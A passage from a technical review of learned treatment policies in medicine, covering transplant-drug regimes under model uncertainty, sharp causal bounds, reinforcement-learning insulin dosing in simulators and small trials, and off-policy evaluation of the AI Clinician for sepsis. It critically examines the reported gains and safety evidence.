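Saghafian proved that as the number of patients grows, the direct method's estimate of a regime's combined value converges to the true value, and the chosen regime converges to the best one. For a fixed regime, the errors in the coefficients become approximately normal. These results require that doctors had some chance of choosing every action at every belief, that the estimating equations have a unique solution, and that the class of candidate regimes is not too complex. They also require that the best regime is unique and that the set of models contains the ones that give this regime its highest and lowest values.

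Another condition is that the beliefs and treatments form a stationary process, meaning that their statistical pattern does not change over time. Saghafian states that the case study meets all the conditions, but this one is hard to reconcile with how transplant patients are treated. They usually receive high doses of tacrolimus in the first months and may move to lower doses later.

More importantly, "best" means best for the chosen set of models. If none of the four is right, more data will bring the method closer to the best compromise among them.

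The main methods also require sequential ignorability given the belief, which means that doctors may respond to the patient's hidden condition, but only to the extent that a belief computed from the records reflects it. Saghafian argues that this assumption is milder than usual and that it holds here because the reward depends on the hidden condition only through the belief. But next month's test results depend on the patient's actual condition. If a doctor raises the dose because of signs of rejection that are missing from the records, the dose will still be related to those results for reasons the belief does not capture.

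For such cases, Saghafian extended both methods. The extended versions require a limit $\eta$ on how strongly hidden information affects treatment. If $\eta=2$, knowing the hidden condition can at most double or halve the probability of any treatment. The simulations used $\eta=1.02$, a change of at most 2%. In the example of the frail patients, doctors treated half of all patients but only 20% of the sturdy ones, so $\eta$ would have to be 2.5. The possible errors multiply from month to month. Over a year, they can reach a factor of 1.27 if $\eta=1.02$ and about 60,000 if $\eta=2.5$, which would make the resulting bounds useless. Saghafian acknowledges that the bounds can widen exponentially with the number of decisions.

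### The reported gains

The case study uses the doctors' own practice as the baseline and evaluates it with the same models and the same $\alpha$. The table shows the estimated total of discounted quality-of-life scores.

| Pessimism α | Observed practice | Direct method | Safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.472 | 2.085 | 1.949 |
| 0.25 | 1.468 | 1.939 | 1.888 |
| 0.5 | 1.464 | 1.794 | 1.786 |
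| 0.75 | 1.460 | 1.648 | 1.682 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 1.609 | 1.606 |

Saghafian reports that the direct method improves on practice by 10% to 42% and the safe method by 10% to 32%. The standard for judging the regimes differs from row to row, so the lower gains at high values of $\alpha$ do not mean that patients would do worse under the regimes at those values.

If the published scores and discount factor are the ones behind the table, the gains are impossible. The best condition earns 0.95/12 a month, so a patient who stayed in it forever would earn

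$$\frac{0.95/12}{1-0.95}=1.583.$$

All ten estimates for the learned regimes exceed this maximum. The highest, 2.085, corresponds to an average quality of life of 1.25 on a scale where perfect health is 1. If the estimates for observed practice are about right, no regime could improve on that practice by more than about 9%.

A likely cause is over-optimism from choosing the highest of many estimates, which are noisier here because some importance weights are large. The published confidence intervals give little indication of this because they reflect variation between repetitions of the computation. They do not show how the results would vary with a different group of patients, and they cannot reveal a bias common to all the repetitions.

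The table also does not show how the learned regimes would differ from current practice. Doctors usually start with high doses of tacrolimus and later lower them for some patients, and they give insulin mainly when tests indicate diabetes or prediabetes. Saghafian compares the value of the regimes but not their prescriptions, so a transplant doctor cannot tell whether the advice is to reduce tacrolimus sooner, start insulin earlier or do something else. The article leaves the question of whether doctors could interpret the regimes to future research.

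#### The test against an oracle

In a second experiment, Saghafian simulated 100 patients over 10 visits and gave the two methods ten causal models, all wrong. At every value of $\alpha$, both methods lost less than 0.6% relative to an imaginary oracle that knows the true model and the best regime under it. The loss was smallest at about $\alpha=0.25$, which suggests that an intermediate setting is more robust than the most optimistic or most pessimistic one. Saghafian calls the results a proof of concept and declines to generalise from them.

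According to the article, the simulation draws each patient's beliefs at random from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the treatment, and the score depends only on the belief. If so, every regime has the same true value. It would be about 1.39, the value of an average score over the nine conditions, and the estimate for the observed regime at $\alpha=0.5$ is 1.389. The direct method's reported improvement of up to 37% would then be entirely estimation error. The small loss relative to the oracle would show little, because no choice of treatment could have lowered the value.

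### What records can establish without ignorability

In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) take a more cautious approach. They compute the range of values for a regime that are compatible with the records, rather than a single estimate.

The idea for a single decision comes from the economist Charles Manski. In the example of the frail patients, half the patients took the drug, and 12.5% of all patients took it and died. The records don't show how the other half would have fared on the drug. If everyone had taken it, the death rate would therefore have been between 12.5%, if all of the other half survived, and 62.5%, if all of them died. Similarly, if nobody had taken it, the death rate would have been between 8% and 58%. The true rates, 17.5% and 25%, lie within these ranges. The ranges overlap too much to show which choice is better, but an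 analyst using them would not confidently conclude that a useful drug should be withheld.

In general, if patients in state $s$ received treatment $a$ and moved to $s'$ with probability $P(s',a\mid s)$, the chance $q(s')$ of moving there if everyone received $a$ satisfies

$$P(s',a\mid s)\;\le\;q(s')\;\le\;P(s',a\mid s)+P(\text{not }a\mid s).$$

The width of this interval is the share of patients who received something else, and more records do not narrow it. Alvarez and Ferrando treat the recorded proportions as exactly known, so any sampling error would add to this uncertainty.

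For a sequence of treatments, they use these intervals as uncertainty sets and work backwards as in robust planning, once for the worst case and once for the best. This is valid if confounding is short-lived, meaning that a hidden factor may affect the treatment and the patient's next state but can matter afterwards only through that state. A brief flare of symptoms or a faulty laboratory reading might fit this description. Because a new factor arises at each visit, independently of earlier ones, the worst cases at different visits can occur together, so rectangularity is the right assumption here, although it suited differences between patients badly.

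Alvarez and Ferrando proved that the resulting bounds are sharp. For each end of the range, there is a causal model that fits the records perfectly and produces that value, so nobody can narrow the range without adding information or assumptions.

#### Two HIV treatment decisions

In one example, Alvarez and Ferrando use a published teaching data set of a million hypothetical HIV patients, who may receive treatment at each of two visits. The outcome is the CD4 count. They allow hidden confounding at the first visit but not the second.

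Half the patients received treatment at the first visit. By the second visit, 19.6% of all patients were in this treated half and had a low viral load, and 30.4% were in it and had a high one. Those who then had treatment again reached average CD4 counts of 130.2 and 162.8 respectively. (In these invented data, the patients with a high viral load end up with more CD4 cells.) The worst case for treating everyone at both visits puts the missing half of patients entirely in the group with the lower count:

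$$0.696\times130.2+0.304\times162.8=140.1.$$

In the best case, they are all in the other group, and the result is 156.4. The table compares the four fixed regimes, and its middle column gives the estimate under the assumption of no hidden confounding.

| Regime | Lowest possible CD4 count | Standard estimate | Highest possible CD4 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at both visits | 140.1 | 150.1 | 156.4 |
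| Treat at the second only | 118.6 | 125.0 | 134.9 |
| Treat at the first only | 115.2 | 125.0 | 131.4 |
| Never treat | 93.7 | 100.0 | 109.8 |

Treating at both visits is the best of the four regimes whatever the hidden factor was, because its lowest possible value exceeds the highest possible value of every other regime. This conclusion needs only weak assumptions about the first visit, but it assumes no hidden confounding at the second. The records don't show whether treating only early is better than treating only late.

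#### When doctors rarely choose a treatment

The other example concerns a biomarker with low, medium and high levels, where high is bad. At the first visit, doctors gave standard treatment to 30% of the patients with a medium reading and intensive treatment to 70%. The usual estimates favour standard treatment, with a value of 0.683 compared with 0.615. However, the range of possible values is much wider for standard treatment (0.485 to 0.730) than for intensive treatment (0.551 to 0.656), because 70% of these patients did not receive standard treatment.

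Worst-case planning therefore reverses the advice and recommends intensive treatment. Across all patients, the resulting regime guarantees a value of 0.526, compared with 0.493 for the regime based on standard estimates. If there was no hidden confounding, the worst-case regime has a value of 0.578, compared with 0.612 for the standard one.

The two ranges overlap, so the records do not show which treatment works better, and the reversal is not evidence in favour of intensive treatment. Worst-case planning penalises rare treatments regardless of their merits, so it tends to preserve existing practice. That is a reasonable default when existing practice is good, but if doctors had wrongly avoided an effective treatment, following the same rule would lead them to keep avoiding it.

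The method would also work poorly for twelve monthly decisions after a kidney transplant. If a regime matched what doctors did for 70% of patients each month, the records would determine every step of the year for only $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%, of patients. For everyone else, the method would have to assume the worst and best cases for at least one step, and the range of possible values would probably be too wide to guide prescribing.

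### Who chooses the models

In the transplant study, the analyst chooses the nine hidden conditions, the starting estimate and how far the other models may differ from it. The doctor then chooses $\alpha$, perhaps using a questionnaire about attitudes to uncertainty. Saghafian calls this two-way personalisation and argues that doctors find it hard to follow advice that ignores their own preferences. But two patients in the same condition could then receive different drugs because one has a more pessimistic doctor, even though the patients bear the consequences.

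The choice of $\alpha$ matters less than the choice of models. Suppose an analyst studying the drug for frail patients builds a set of models around the recorded effect, allowing for a 5-point to 13-point increase in deaths. The drug looks harmful under every model in the set, so the optimist and the pessimist both withhold it. The true effect, a reduction of 7.5 points, lies outside the set, so the "worst case" no longer limits how badly the policy can do. Any set built by adding models close to an estimate from confounded records carries this risk. The Baum–Welch algorithm can infer hidden conditions that leave traces in the test results, but it cannot infer a reason for treatment that left no trace in them.

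Alvarez and Ferrando derive their sets from the records, so the analyst does not have to choose a distance or a limit like $\eta$. The analyst must still decide at which visits hidden confounding may occur, and must assume that it never persists. Alvarez and Ferrando explicitly exclude chronic frailty and fixed social circumstances, although these are among the most likely reasons doctors treat patients differently.

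Persistent differences between patients can make the bounds badly wrong. In an invented example, half of a hospital's transplant patients are prone to rejection, and doctors recognise them by signs that are not in the records. Doctors give these patients high doses of tacrolimus in both of the first two months and give everyone else low doses. No patient rejects the kidney in the first month. In the second, 40% of the prone patients reject it despite the high doses, but only 10% of the others would have done so on the same doses. If everyone had high doses, the rate would therefore be 25%. In the records, every patient who had a high dose in the first month had another in the second, so the calculation treats no outcomes as missing at the second step. It gives a range from 40% to 40%, which shows no uncertainty and excludes the true rate.

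Other researchers limit the strength of hidden confounding instead of its duration, but someone has to choose the limit. Some use instrumental variables, factors that affect which treatment a patient receives and affect the outcome only through that treatment. Randomisation is more reliable where possible. Alvarez and Ferrando point out that results from a randomised substudy can narrow the set for a particular state and treatment. In the biomarker example, a trial among patients with a medium reading at the first visit could settle the only decision on which the two regimes differ.

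## Insulin dosing: from simulated patients to trials

It takes hours to notice that an insulin dosing policy suits a patient badly, whereas in liver disease or HIV it can take months or years. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, so they inject it or wear a pump. They need a slow background (basal) supply and a larger dose, called a bolus, at meals or when glucose is high. Continuous glucose monitors, small sensors worn on the body, take a reading every few minutes, so the effect of a dose is soon visible.

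The same dose of insulin can affect two people very differently. In an invented example, two people both have a glucose level of 300 mg/dL and a target of 120. One unit of insulin lowers the first person's glucose by 20 mg/dL and the second person's by 40, so the first needs 9 units and the second needs 4.5. A dose based on their average response, 30 mg/dL per unit, would be 6 units for both. That would leave the first person at 180, the upper end of the usual target range, and take the second to 60. A level below 70 counts as hypoglycaemia, and a further fall can cause confusion, seizures or coma. A few hours of high glucose usually do much less harm, so an overdose is more serious than an equally large underdose.

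In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (2016), Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou warned that differences between patients may limit reinforcement learning in medicine, because the algorithms have several settings that need tuning for each patient. They automated the tuning for type 1 diabetes by estimating how much information each patient's insulin record carried about their glucose.

### Thirty virtual patients

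Researchers cannot let an untested program experiment on people, so they train dosing policies on simulated ones. Many use descendants of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the American drug regulator accepts for computer trials. Its differential equations follow carbohydrate from the stomach to the blood, insulin from under the skin to the blood and liver, and glucose between the blood and the tissues. In the version that Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, used, insulin makes the tissues absorb glucose at the rate

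$$U=\frac{(V_{m0}+V_{mx}X)\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}.$$

Here $G_t$ is the glucose in the tissues and $X$ is the current strength of insulin's action. The constant $V_{mx}$ scales insulin's effect on absorption, so if it is twice as high in one patient as in another, the same insulin has twice the effect. The program choosing the doses can only infer this constant from how glucose responds.

A widely used set of virtual patients has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, with weights from 24 to 111 kg. They also differ in how quickly they absorb food and insulin and how quickly they clear insulin from the blood. Some studies add variation within each patient. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) varied adults' insulin sensitivity by 30% and moved mealtimes by about an hour. It also simulated errors in patients' estimates of the carbohydrate in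 their meals, from 30% too low to 10% too high.

With so few virtual patients, researchers often have little to test a policy on except the patients they trained it on. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained and tested on the same three patients, the one of median weight in each age group. A patient of median weight may still respond to insulin unusually, and success with the training patients is weak evidence that a policy would work for others.

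### Training on one patient and testing on nine

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient and then applied it to the nine others in the same age group. They did this for type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump and type 2 without one, using eight algorithms designed for safety. These algorithms look for the policy that solves

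$$\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is a cost for dangerous glucose levels and $d$ is the highest acceptable total cost. Both expectations use the training patient's equations. A policy that meets the limit is therefore safe for that patient, but perhaps not for others.

Kwon and colleagues measured time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For seven of the eight algorithms, average time in range was 83% to 89% in the training patients but only 74% to 78% in other patients, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. These seven algorithms met the 80% target only in the training patients. The eighth averaged 37% even in the training patients.

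They also reported a risk index,

$$r(G)=10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2,$$

which is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions. A level of 50 scores about the same as 250, so the index treats a small drop below the range as seriously as a much larger rise above it. For the same seven algorithms the average index was 3.3 to 4.8 on the training patients and 5.7 to 6.6 on the others. This shows more danger overall, but not how much of it came from hypoglycaemia.

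The simulator also blocks any bolus when the glucose reading is below 70, and it assumes that patients follow every recommendation it allows. Without the block, the unsuitable policies would probably have done more harm.

Training on one patient is a severe test, but Luo's thesis suggests that training on a more varied group is also difficult. It compares 12 common algorithms on simulators for four treatment problems, first with identical patients, then with patients whose bodies handle drugs differently, and finally with added measurement noise and missing values. The table gives the average reward for some of the algorithms on the glucose simulator. The simple rule is whichever performs best of random doses, no insulin and the maximum dose.

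| Policy | Identical patients | Varied patients | Varied patients, noise and missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 170.6 | −151.6 | −153.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 119.1 | −144.6 | −150.8 |
| Deep Q-network with memory | −7.3 | −169.0 | −167.6 |
| TD3 | −244.2 | −233.6 | −234.0 |
| Simple rule | −187.9 | −182.9 | −184.4 |

With varied patients, none of the 12 algorithms had a positive average reward, and four did worse than the simple rule. Noise and missing values made little further difference. The standard deviation of the best algorithm's results also rose from 1.5 to 94. These rewards combine glucose risk, sudden changes and survival to the end of the day, so they do not translate into time in range.

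On a simulator of combined radiotherapy and chemotherapy, however, several algorithms did about as well with varied patients as with identical ones, and no algorithm was best everywhere. Adding memory, which should in principle help a program infer what kind of patient it is treating, improved one algorithm on the glucose simulator but made others worse, including the deep Q-network in the table.

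Luo also asked large language models to recommend doses for simulated patients. With clinical guidance in the prompt, some matched or beat the reinforcement learning programs, but they also confused units and recommended unsafe doses.

### Caution where the records are thin

In intensive care, doctors give insulin through a drip, including to patients without diabetes, and hospitals record every change. Luo used data from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, on 3,035 patients who received short-acting insulin infusions at least once a day on average. Each policy chooses one of five infusion rates. The learned policies performed about as well as the doctors under off-policy evaluation, a method that the sepsis research examines more closely.

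The records cover these choices unevenly. In hourly data, patients received no infusion 73% of the time and the highest rate 2% of the time. Hypoglycaemia is also rare. In the larger group that Luo used to predict it, glucose fell below 70 mg/dL within two hours in 1.3% of cases and within six hours in 2.5%. A program therefore has the least evidence about large doses and hypoglycaemia, their most dangerous consequence.

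One remedy is to train several value estimates and rely on them less where they disagree. The analyst draws random samples from the records, with replacement, and fits a separate estimate $Q_k$ to each sample. The estimates will be similar where there are many relevant cases and will usually differ where there are few. If $\bar Q(s,a)$ is their average and $\sigma(s,a)$ their standard deviation, a pessimistic value is

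$$\underline Q(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\kappa\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Each recorded step then updates the estimates by

$$Q_k(s,a)\leftarrow Q_k(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\underline Q(s',a')-Q_k(s,a)\big].$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning update, except that the pessimistic value replaces the usual estimate of future reward. The policy chooses the dose with the highest pessimistic value.

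Suppose that, for patients in a certain condition, the records contain 400 cases of a 4-unit dose, with an average result of 5.0, and nine cases of an 8-unit dose, with an average result of 5.6. If individual results have a standard deviation of 3, the standard errors are 0.15 and 1.0. Subtracting one standard error from each average ($\kappa=1$) gives pessimistic values of about 4.85 and 4.6, so the policy gives 4 units, whereas ordinary Q-learning would give 8. The subtraction also counteracts over-optimism.

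Conservative Q-learning, which Perera and colleagues include among the methods that have made learning from records more stable, uses a single estimate and penalises rare actions directly. In its simplest form, each pass through the records adds to $Q(s,a)$ an amount proportional to

$$\beta(a\mid s)-\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

Here $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of recorded decisions in state $s$ in which action $a$ was chosen. The second term is the share the action would get if the program chose at random but favoured actions with high estimates. If all five infusion rates start with equal estimates, that share is 0.2 for each. With the overall proportions in Luo's records, the adjustment is $0.73-0.2=0.53$ for no infusion and $0.02-0.2=-0.18$ for the highest rate. The program therefore needs strong evidence of benefit before it recommends this rarely used rate.

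Both methods keep a policy close to what doctors usually did, including any bad habits. They also don't account for differences between patients. If the 4-unit dose is dangerous for one patient in ten, each random sample of the 400 cases will contain roughly the same mixture of patients. The estimates of the average will therefore be similar, and the pessimistic value will hardly change.

Kwon and colleagues tried a safeguard that adapts to the individual. Their forecasting model combines several basic patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to the patient's data. Before the policy acts, the model predicts glucose after each possible dose. A "shield" then makes the policy less likely to choose a dose if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above hypoglycaemia. They proved that a dose that passes this check avoids hypoglycaemia over the forecast period with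 at least the probability that the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high. But the policy can still occasionally choose a dose that failed. The shield also makes no forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there made it overreact.

In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by an average of 4.5 points across the eight algorithms, with gains ranging from almost none to 8 points. The largest gain overall was 14 points, in type 2 diabetes with a pump. For people with type 2 diabetes and no pump, time in range improved, but three algorithms produced more variable glucose levels. A simpler shield with fixed rules often gave worse results than no shield. Its large corrections caused hypoglycaemia, which led to extra meals, high glucose and further corrections.

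The forecasts were off by only 2.8 mg/dL on average over two hours, so a margin of 10 mg/dL is generous in the simulator, but real patients are much harder to predict.

### Learning from 12,981 hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues developed a dosing system called RL-DITR and tried it on hospital patients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They trained it on the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. Each day has seven time points, from before breakfast to bedtime.

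The system consists of a patient model and a policy. The patient model summarises a person's history, including test results, diagnoses, drugs and doctors' notes, as a list of numbers. Given an insulin dose, it predicts the list at the next time point and uses that to predict the glucose level. The policy uses this model as a simulator, selecting a dose of 1 to 40 units and then using the predicted result to select the next dose. To plan a day, it compares several sequences of doses and keeps the ten most promising at each step.

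Wang and colleagues trained the policy to minimise the sum of three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{records}}+L_{\text{simulated}}+L_{\text{doctors}}.$$

The first favours doses that preceded good glucose levels in the records, and the second favours doses that do well in the patient model. The third penalises any difference from the dose the doctor gave. This is another form of caution, because it keeps the policy within normal practice.

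The patient model's average error was 2.13 mmol/L, or about 38 mg/dL. A forecast of 100 mg/dL is within the target range but only 30 mg/dL above hypoglycaemia, which is less than the average error. The model forecast up to a day ahead from a few daily readings, which is harder than making the two-hour forecasts in the simulator. Even so, a 10-point margin would give little protection against errors of this size.

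The reward also does not distinguish mild from severe low glucose. Calculated from the standard risk formula, it is 1 at about 112 mg/dL, 0 at 180 and −1 from about 220 upwards. It is also −1 at every level below 70, so a reading of 30, which can be fatal, gets the same reward as 65 or 220.

Average forecasts can hide such readings. The patient model learns to predict glucose by minimising squared error, which pushes its predictions towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a dose is equally likely to take a patient to 54 or 162 mg/dL. The average glucose level, 108, would earn a reward of 0.99, but the average of the rewards for the two outcomes is −0.30. If the policy learns from the average forecast, the dose will look excellent. The penalty for departing from doctors' doses reduces this danger if doctors avoid such doses.

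Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the system with 15 doctors on 226 doses for 40 patients. They measured how closely the doses matched those recommended by three specialists, but not whether patients benefited. The system's doses differed from the specialists' by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

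Patients whose actual doses were close to the system's recommendations also tended to have better glucose control. This is weak evidence for the system, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients whose glucose is already hard to control.

### Sixteen patients for five days

The trial took place in a Shanghai hospital between June and October 2022. For up to five days, sixteen patients with type 2 diabetes received doses based on the system's recommendations. The patients did not know how their doctors chose the doses, but there was no control group.

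Doctors chose the initial insulin regimen, reviewed the system's recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them. They accepted 90.2%. The trial therefore tested the system and the doctors together, and it could not show any harm the rejected recommendations might have caused.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean finger-prick glucose | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
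| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |

Glucose control improved substantially, and time in hypoglycaemia stayed below 20 minutes a day on average. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, defined in the trial as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L (about 40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help.

But these patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control and ate standard meals, so ordinary care would probably have improved their results too. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin would lower mean glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L. In the trial it fell by 2.5, from 11.1 to 8.6. The trial shows that the system can work in a supervised hospital ward, but it doesn't show that the system is better than a doctor.

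The 16-patient trial was also far too small to establish safety. If the system caused severe hypoglycaemia in 1% of patients over five days, there would be an 85% chance of no cases among 16 patients. Even if the true risk were 17%, there would be a 5% chance of no cases. The risk could also be much higher for the few patients who are unusually sensitive to insulin, and a group of 16 may not include any of them.

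Some harms would not have appeared in a larger trial of the same design. Five days is too short to detect damage to the eyes, kidneys or heart. At home, people exercise, skip meals and misjudge doses, whereas the trial scheduled no physical activity. It excluded pregnant women and patients with a planned operation, so it provides no evidence about them. The seven daily glucose readings that guided dosing also left a gap between bedtime and breakfast. Patients wore continuous monitors, but the monitor readings did not influence treatment and the alarms were off. Outside a trial, low blood glucose during the night could go unnoticed.

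### Randomised trials

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a later trial that added a control group. It randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes to a computer-based dosing system or to treatment by senior specialists. The system's glucose control was non-inferior to the specialists', and the system did not increase the risk of adverse events.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, gives figures for what appears to be the same study, by Ying and colleagues. Over five days, hospital patients spent 76.4% of the time in range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the system could be slightly worse or considerably better than the specialists. The review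 describes the system as driven by machine learning, which is not necessarily reinforcement learning.

Compared with the 16-patient trial, this is much stronger evidence that a computer can match specialists on average in hospital, but it is still weak evidence about rare harms. If about 75 patients used the system, there would be a 47% chance that none of them would experience a harm that affects 1% of patients.

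Evidence from type 1 diabetes is similar. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises a randomised trial by Nimri and colleagues (2020) that compared automated and physician adjustment of insulin doses. Patients spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range with automated adjustment and 51.6% with physician adjustment. Again, the summary does not identify the system as reinforcement learning.

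Larger and longer trials of automated dosing are feasible. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial in which 319 people received either a commercial automated pump or their usual treatment. The pump lowered HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points more than usual treatment did. The paper does not present the pump as a learned policy, but a trial of this length could test one over many more meals, nights and changes in routine than five days in hospital.

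## Sepsis: judging a learned policy from hospital records

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Too much fluid can damage the organs it is meant to protect, and doctors disagree about when to give each treatment and how much to give.

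An insulin dose takes effect within hours, so researchers could try a dosing system on a few supervised patients. In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, and a bad dose can kill the patient. Researchers have therefore mostly judged learned policies using the records of patients whose doctors made their own treatment decisions.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known early system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each record, split it into four-hour steps, and described the patient at each step by 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750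 groups of similar steps, which became the states of a Markov decision process.

At each step the policy chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward comes at the end of the record and is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition matrix by counting transitions and solved the model exactly, as the liver modellers had done.

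The researchers repeated this 500 times, each time using a random 80% of the records to learn a policy and the remaining 20% to evaluate it. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value and tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 American hospitals. There the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

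Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, and called for prospective trials. Later work gives good reasons to doubt the estimate of 84.5.

### How a few patients can decide the estimate

Nobody had treated a patient according to the new policy, so Komorowski and colleagues needed off-policy evaluation. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the policy would have chosen. If $G_i$ is the discounted reward of patient $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is the probability with which doctors chose each action, the estimated value is

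$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\mu(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}.$$

The weight is a product over all the decisions in a patient's stay, so it changes very quickly as the decisions accumulate. In an invented example, doctors choose between two treatments ten times for each patient and give each treatment half the time. The new policy gives its preferred treatment 90% of the time. Each time the doctors give that treatment, the patient's weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each time they give the other, it is multiplied by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The table shows what to expect among 1,000 patients.

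| Decisions matching the policy's preference | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 357 | 35% |
| 9 | 10 | 39.7 | 39% |
| 8 | 44 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 or fewer | 945 | 0.5 or less | 7% |

One patient has 35% of the weight in the estimate. If the other patients' outcomes average 60 on the scale from −100 to +100, the policy's estimated value is 74 if this patient lived and 4 if he died. The effective sample size, the same measure of information used for the weighted HIV records, is about seven patients out of 1,000.

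The AI Clinician's weights were more extreme. Komorowski and colleagues had the evaluated policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 actions. If doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended dose or a particular alternative, then at that step a patient who received the recommended dose counts 2,376 times as much as one who received the alternative. If the policy had always taken its recommended action, any disagreement between doctor and policy would have reduced a patient's weight to zero.

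*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes two alternatives. A direct method fits a model of the policy's value, which gives steadier results but carries over any errors in the model. A doubly robust method corrects such a model with importance weights, so it too depends on how many patients effectively contribute.

### A second point estimate

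The AI Clinician's policy is optimal only if the estimated transition matrix is right. That matrix is a point estimate, and the 84.5 is a second one with errors of its own. One source of error is $\mu$, which the analyst also has to estimate. In the sepsis chapter of his thesis, Luo trained a model to predict doctors' choices and found that its errors tended to be largest where it gave the recorded action a low probability. Those small probabilities are in the denominator of the weights, so the least reliable predictions have the most influence. When Luo applied calibration, a standard correction that brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies, the largest weights became even larger.

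Choosing the best-looking of 500 policies adds over-optimism. If all 500 were equally good and had independent errors, the best-looking one would appear about three standard errors better than it was. Komorowski and colleagues sensibly guarded against this by testing the chosen policy on data from different hospitals. But a fresh database corrects only for the selection, and any fault in the evaluation method will affect the results from both databases.

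Confidence bounds show how much an estimate might vary with a different sample of patients. Komorowski and colleagues used bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random samples drawn from the records with replacement. In the example above, the patient with the largest weight would be missing from 37% of these samples. If he had died and most of the others had lived, the resulting wide interval would be a useful warning. But if all the patients with large weights had survived, nearly every sample would give a high value, and the interval would be narrow even though the estimate depended on a handful of people.

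The published figures look like the second situation. A survivor with a full record of 18 steps has a discounted return of $100\times0.99^{17}=84.3$, and one with 14 steps has a return of 87.8. The interquartile range for the AI Clinician's value has nearly the same endpoints, 84.3 and 87.7, which suggests that in many of the bootstrap samples nearly all the weight fell on a few survivors.

The estimate of 84.5 is also implausible as a prediction. Depending on the length of the records, it implies that between 0% and about 2% of patients would die. Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%, which agrees well with the doctors' estimate of 56.9. Claims of large benefits have nonetheless persisted. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, repeats an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from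 around 13% to around 5%.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported a less favourable check, in which they held the policy fixed and varied the model of doctors' behaviour 500 times. The lower bound for the policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4% of cases, but in the other third the bounds did not show that the policy was better.

### Random doses that outscore doctors

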